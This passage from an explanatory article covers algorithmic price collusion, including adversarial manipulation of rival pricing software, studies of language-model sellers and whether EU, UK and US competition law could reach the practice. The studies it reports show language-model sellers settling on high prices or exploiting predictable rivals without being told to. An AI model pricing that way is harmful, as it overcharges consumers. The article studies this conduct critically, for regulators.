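If the first seller charges just under $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1/(ep)$ and earns about $1/e$, whichever $p$ it picks. It has no reason to cut its price, and a slight change to the distribution would make it prefer to stay near 1. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, which earns it

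$$\int_{1/e}^{1} p \cdot \frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp = \frac{1}{e}.$$

Buyers pay $2/e$ on average, or about 0.74, although competition would normally drive the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only a small constant lower bound on the price, but their numerical evidence suggests that the true bound is at least $2/e$.

If both sellers use common no-regret algorithms in this winner-take-all market, prices fall to the competitive level. Prices are high when one seller optimises against the other's learning, much as the attacker in the 2023 paper optimises against a frozen rule. But the optimising seller here seeks only its own revenue, and the other seller's gain is a by-product.

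Grondin and colleagues treat that difference as a choice of reward function. Their program tries to exploit its competitor if its reward contains only its own profit, and to collude if the reward also gives some weight to the competitor's market share. They also found that exploitation can arise from unequal settings alone. When they paired two Q-learners and let one explore for longer, that one earned higher profits because it was still adapting after the other had settled.

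### Language-model sellers

A large language model can set prices without any training on the market. In each round, it receives a prompt with its goal and the recent prices and sales, and replies with a new price. Several studies have found that these models reach high prices when they compete with each other, without communicating or being instructed to coordinate or manipulate anyone.

Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four providers in a four-seller version of Calvano and colleagues' market. He ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and told the models only to maximise long-run profit. Four Claude sellers earned profits 79 percent of the way from the one-shot level to the joint-monopoly level, compared with 72 percent for four Gemini sellers and 24 percent for four DeepSeek sellers. Four GPT sellers earned less than the one-shot profit, mostly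 because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 percent, while a market with one of each model reached only 2 percent.

In mixed markets, the sellers that hold the price up profit less than those that undercut them. When two Gemini sellers met two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek covered 87 percent of the distance, compared with 59 percent for Gemini. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only 22 percent of the time. Like the 2023 attacker, DeepSeek profits from a predictable competitor, but nobody set it up to find out how Gemini would react.

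Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that high prices often fall when sellers differ. They used a small open DeepSeek model in the same kind of market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. Two patient sellers charged 22 percent more than the one-shot price. The gap fell to 10 percent when one was told to care only about immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one could not see the other's past prices. The gap was 36 percent with three identical sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

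Keppo and colleagues also ran their model against Q-learners. Prices ended only 2 percent above the one-shot level against a frozen Q-learner, the kind of competitor Rocher and colleagues attack, and 8 percent above it against one that was still learning. The 83-euro hotel room is about 13 percent above the one-shot level. So this language model, which was simply trying to earn money, did not discover adversarial collusion within 1,000 rounds. The 2 percent refers to the lower of the two final prices, so we can't tell from it how the sellers divided the profit.

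*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to adversarial collusion. A language model competed against a fixed rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. The cheaper seller served the whole market, but a tie gave both some sales. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as the rule, so the rule kept raising its price and the model went up with it. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there and split the profit.

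The 2023 attacker also has to match its competitor's prices to share a winner-take-all market equally, but the language model matched prices without a separate exploration phase or a map of the rule's reactions. But it did not find the most profitable response. It could have earned up to 50% more by undercutting the rule in one round and matching it in the next. This was also a single run against a very simple opponent.

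Against opponents that learn, the language models mostly gained by undercutting. In one set-up, Bichler and colleagues gave the model only a summary of its own past results and let it revise its pricing every 25 rounds. It took 71 to 72 percent of total profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning algorithms, including Exp3, by charging less than they did. Some faster learners earned more than the model. One used the model's visible prices to work out what each alternative price would have earned. It stayed a step or two below the model's price, took 71 percent of the profit and eventually brought both prices down.

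None of these three studies ran the 2023 attack on a language-model seller, and no one seems to have published such a test. The method would not work without changes. Lee's sellers choose with some randomness, so the same market history can produce different prices, and they see the last 20 rounds as well as their own notes. With two sellers and 25 prices, there are about $10^{56}$ possible 20-round histories of prices alone, far too many to visit one by one. An attacker would have to learn a general model of how the seller reacts, as Grondin and colleagues' neural network does for Q-learners.

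## Would competition law reach adversarial collusion?

Competition law treats price coordination mainly as something firms do together. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and also concerted practices, which are coordination that falls short of an agreement. The UK's Chapter I prohibition covers both too, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement. In adversarial collusion, one seller acts alone, and the owner of the manipulated algorithm may never find out.

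Rocher and colleagues therefore think that the practice could escape current law, depending on the circumstances. They suggest that EU law might still apply in two ways. The conduct might be a concerted practice if an authority proved that the competitor had become aware of the manipulation, or an abuse if the attacker held a dominant position.

### What would make it a concerted practice?

Rocher and colleagues write that the EU's Court of Justice seems to leave firms free to set their own prices, as long as they don't coordinate. For this they cite the European Commission's 1984 *Wood Pulp* decision, but there the Commission fined pulp producers for coordinating. The freedom comes from the Court, which annulled most of that decision in 1993. It held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Firms may also adapt intelligently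 to their competitors' current and expected conduct. An attacker that watches public prices and plans around competitors' reactions could describe its conduct in much the same way.

The idea that awareness matters has some support in *Eturas*, a 2016 case about travel agencies that used the same online booking system. The system's operator announced a limit on discounts in a message and then built the limit into the software. The Court held that the technical limit alone did not show that an agency had colluded. It required proof that the agency knew of the message, or other evidence that it had tacitly agreed.

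A manipulated seller receives no such message. It sees a competitor's price go up and its own software follow. Even if the seller works out why, leaving the software on could count as the intelligent adaptation that the 1993 judgment allows. Evidence of awareness would also be scarce, because the attacker shares its profits so that the manipulated seller has no reason to look into its own algorithm.

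### The American agreement requirement and Project Nessie

US courts treat tacit collusion as legal when it consists only of firms reacting to each other. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, traces this reasoning to a 1962 article by Donald Turner, who argued that every seller takes its competitors' likely reactions into account, so a ban would penalise ordinary business decisions. In 1992, a federal appeals court asked how anyone could order a firm to ignore those reactions when setting its prices.

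Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act goes further than the Sherman Act. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and can apply to a firm acting alone. In the closest real case to the 2023 attack, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used Section 5 against Amazon over a pricing tool called Project Nessie.

According to the FTC's complaint, Nessie predicted whether the online store with the lowest price for a product would follow an Amazon price increase. If that seemed likely, Amazon raised its price. It kept the higher price if the other store followed and went back to the old one if not. The FTC alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. The complaint also says that Amazon paused the tool during Prime Day and the holiday season, when the media and customers were paying more attention (Insurance Journal, 2023). Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesman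 told Search Engine Land that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company scrapped it because it didn't work as intended (*Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*).

In September 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim, without deciding whether the allegations are true. The judge treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, which the FTC Act can reach if the FTC shows anticompetitive intent.

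Intent should be easier to show for adversarial collusion than for most pricing software, because the attacker's program includes the competitor's profit in its goal and the attacker gives up profit it could have earned by exploiting the competitor. In *As AI Regulations and Price-Fixing Allegations Pick Up*, which discusses the 2023 paper, Deng (2025) expects antitrust agencies to scrutinise firms that knowingly use algorithms designed to collude, and adds that enforcers and opposing parties can uncover an algorithm's design during litigation. Adversarial competition would leave less evidence, since a program that maximises its owner's profit looks like any other pricing program. An investigator would have to rely on the exploration phase or on internal documents about its purpose.

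Section 5 carries no criminal penalties, and private parties can't sue under it. The FTC took a broad view of its powers in a 2022 policy statement, but Schwartz doubts that view will last under the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, who often dissented from the earlier leadership's enforcement actions.

### Sethi's case for using the Sherman Act

Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the Sherman Act already covers tacit collusion by algorithms, even when each firm runs its own software. On this view, tacit collusion between people is legal only because courts can't reliably tell it from competition and have no practical remedy for it. Algorithms remove both difficulties because experts can read the code or test a copy, and a court can order a firm to change or delete an algorithm without setting prices itself. Using an algorithm with collusive features would then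 be evidence of a "tacit agreement", even if the firms never communicated.

The argument is stronger on proof and remedy than on whether there is an agreement. An agreement needs a second party, and in adversarial collusion that could only be the manipulated seller. Sethi argues that an unlawful agreement does not require shared intent, but a court that accepted this might have to hold the manipulated seller liable along with the attacker.

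Sethi's tests would also have trouble with the 2023 attack. For hard-coded rules, experts would check whether the program makes its price depend on a competitor's behaviour. The attacker's program does this, but so does one that always undercuts the cheapest seller by a cent, and Sethi accepts that competition consists of responding aggressively to competitors' prices. For learning algorithms, experts would run a copy in a simulated market and see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. The 2023 attacker is built to lead the market back to the most profitable sequence it has found, not to punish anyone. In the simulation, it might not lead the market back unless the simulated opponent could be manipulated in the same way as the real one.

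Sethi suggests, among other remedies, barring learning algorithms from using competitors' past prices while still letting them respond to current ones. But once the attacker has made its plan, it needs only the current pair of prices to carry it out.

Other writers doubt that the law on collusion is the right tool. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law can't solve the problem because a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without collusion. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, objects to applying a framework designed around human behaviour. The economist Mallesh Pai said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that without a threat or an agreement, it is very hard for a regulator to object that prices feel wrong.

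### Abuse of a dominant position

Article 102 of the EU treaty applies to firms acting alone, so it doesn't require a second party, but the attacker has to be dominant. The paper's press release, *Online consumers at risk from ‘intelligent’ price manipulation* (Rocher, 2023), describes adversarial collusion as a practice in which "one dominant firm" manipulates sellers with weaker algorithms. Neither seller in the experiments is dominant in the legal sense, since the two differ only in their software. Rocher's own statement in the release fits the experiments better: "More sophisticated algorithms can manipulate weaker algorithms". Rocher also says that the algorithms "collude together", although only the attacker's is designed to do so.

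Dominance means being able to act largely independently of competitors and customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) that the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a market share of 40 percent. Under adversarial collusion with two sellers, each has half the market and is above that level, though three equal sellers would each have a third and fall below it. Even with two sellers, it would be odd to call the attacker independent of its competitor, because its whole strategy is to plan around that competitor's reactions.

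Even a dominant attacker would be liable only if it committed an abuse. Rocher and colleagues suggest that sharing profits could be abusive because it discourages competitors from becoming more efficient. That is an unusual theory of harm, since the competitor stays in the market and earns more than it would under normal competition. The immediate victims are the customers, who pay too much. Adversarial competition can leave the competitor with no customers, but the attacker does this by charging less than the competitor and still well above cost, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary undercutting.

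The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, adopted on 3 September 2026, deal with conduct that excludes competitors, so they don't cover overcharging as such. They do mention algorithms in connection with collective dominance, where several firms together hold a dominant position. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, notes that the Commission has rarely acted against collective dominance based on tacit coordination, but says enforcement may still be warranted in some cases, such as when firms use algorithms.

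An authority might try to apply this to an attacker and a competitor whose prices move together. It would still need to show that the two hold their position jointly, even though one may not know about the coordination, and that they abused that position. The guidelines leave room for such a case but don't specifically address one-sided manipulation.

### The CMA's four scenarios

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a power that fits the problem better. Its *AI and collusion* (March 2026) sorts algorithmic collusion into four scenarios taken from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

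| Scenario | How prices rise | How adversarial collusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic collusion | Firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | The sellers never agree on anything |
| Hub and spoke | Competing firms exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data provider | Each seller has its own software, and the attacker uses public prices |
| Predictable agent | Algorithms react predictably to the market, which softens competition | One seller deliberately studies and exploits the other's predictability |
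| Autonomous AI | Systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate without human intent | The attacker's owner chooses joint profit as the goal |

The predictable agent scenario is the closest to adversarial collusion, because the attack depends on a stationary competitor. But in Ezrachi and Stucke's version, as Schwartz describes it, all the firms choose predictable software knowing it will help keep prices high. In the 2023 market, only the attacker has such a plan. Schwartz therefore proposes a fifth scenario, the "gullible agent", for software that follows a competitor's price upwards although its owner does not intend to collude. This scenario is broader than adversarial collusion, because a gullible agent can raise prices even when neither firm intends it.

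For predictable agents, the Chapter I prohibition applies only if there is an agreement or concerted practice. The CMA adds that it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, which examines how a whole market works, without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. In a market with an attacker, the CMA could concentrate on the effects of the pricing software and wouldn't have to prove what the manipulated seller knew. It could, for example, consider changes to the repricing tools that a marketplace offers its sellers. But a market investigation is a weaker deterrent, because it changes what firms do in future, whereas a business that breaches Chapter I can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

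### Cases about shared software

Most current enforcement concerns hub-and-spoke arrangements. On 24 February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. According to its case page, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the CMA suspects the hotel chains of sharing competitively sensitive information through a data provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the CMA has not yet decided whether it has enough evidence for formal objections. The attacker in the 2023 paper also reduces its uncertainty about a competitor's future prices, but it does so by watching the market rather than by receiving confidential data.

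American courts have reached different results on shared software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025 that competitors don't form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Claims against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, and MultiPlan, which calculates payments for health insurers, survived motions to dismiss. According to Sethi, those courts relied on evidence that competitors had exchanged nonpublic data. None of these rulings would help much against an attacker that uses its own software and public prices. If anything, *Gibson* makes Sethi's reading of the Sherman Act harder to defend, because the attacker and its competitor don't even share a supplier.

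State and local rules have a similar focus. PYMNTS, in *The Algorithmic Middleman in a Hub-and-Spoke Conspiracy* (2026), describes an "expanding patchwork" of them. New York's 2025 law targets software that coordinates rents among landlords, and RealPage has challenged it in court. *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, from SCOCAblog, explains that California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, still requires an agreement. A 2025 amendment on pricing algorithms covers those that two or more people use. A federal bill introduced in 2024 would presume an agreement where competitors share nonpublic, sensitive data through a pricing algorithm, but that presumption would not cover the attacker either.

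### Who should carry the burden?

When the paper came out, de Montjoye called on regulators in the UK, the US and the EU to consider how adversarial pricing could harm consumers, and asked academics and policymakers to study the issue together. The paper includes more specific proposals.

Rocher and colleagues suggest that agencies could restrict algorithms that explicitly maximise shared profits, for example through a rebuttable presumption. An investigator would have to prove that the algorithm does this, and the seller would then have to justify it. Some sellers could, such as a marketplace that earns commission on other sellers' sales and so has an ordinary business interest in how well they do. This is the fairest of the proposals because the burden falls on the firm that designed the manipulation.

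A presumption based only on a program's stated goal would also be easy to avoid. Grondin and colleagues' program colluded without the competitor's profit in its goal, and language-model sellers have reached high prices when told only to maximise their own profit. The presumption would cover neither case, so investigators would still need to test how the software behaves.

Rocher and colleagues also suggest treating the use of a weak algorithm as price signalling, in which a firm lets competitors know how it intends to price. An investigator would have to show that the algorithm was predictable enough for competitors to read. This approach would make the manipulated seller liable, though it may have lost money and may only have switched on a tool that the marketplace provided. The 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment is also an obstacle. The Court held that the producers' quarterly price announcements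 to customers were not in themselves an infringement, because they did not reduce each producer's uncertainty about what the others would do. A seller that has only installed predictable software has announced less than those producers did.

Schwartz rejects a similar American proposal to treat pricing algorithms as public announcements. Thousands of small sellers use the simple rules that Amazon and Walmart offer, and few of them could tell whether their own use harms competition. Schwartz writes that it "strains credulity" to treat accidental gullibility as an announcement.

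Even so, Schwartz would regulate the manipulated side. Any learning algorithm is likely to discover how a simple price-matching rule works, and stopping it would mean hiding competitors' prices from it, which would also keep it from responding usefully to the market. Schwartz proposes a duty of care, modelled on proposals to hold software makers liable for poor security. Firms would have to make sure their pricing algorithms were not unreasonably easy to lead into setting high prices. Nobody would have to prove intent. In the US this would probably need new legislation, and Schwartz would let the FTC enforce the duty against suppliers of pricing software as well as the sellers who use it.

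A duty of care makes most sense for adversarial collusion because a seller that gains from the higher prices has no reason to fix its software, while one that loses profit to an attacker already does. Such a duty might lead small sellers to give up automated pricing or move to a few large suppliers, which could make prices less competitive. Schwartz replies that the big marketplaces already supply many of the simple tools and could improve them at fairly low cost.

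It is less clear that better tools would be safe. Schwartz expects even a modest increase in complexity to make collusion much harder, but long training did not protect Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners from exploitation. Software that an attacker could manipulate might therefore still meet a standard that only required sellers to use a learning algorithm.

Guidance on robustness, which Rocher and colleagues also recommend, would be the easiest proposal to adopt because nobody would have to prove a violation. Regulators could use it to ask suppliers to run known attacks on a copy of their software before selling it, and to report how far the attacks raised prices. In its March 2026 advice, the CMA tells businesses to examine their data and algorithms where necessary, and to consider stress-testing prompts and adding explicit constraints against collusion. It does not ask them to check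 whether a competitor could manipulate the software.
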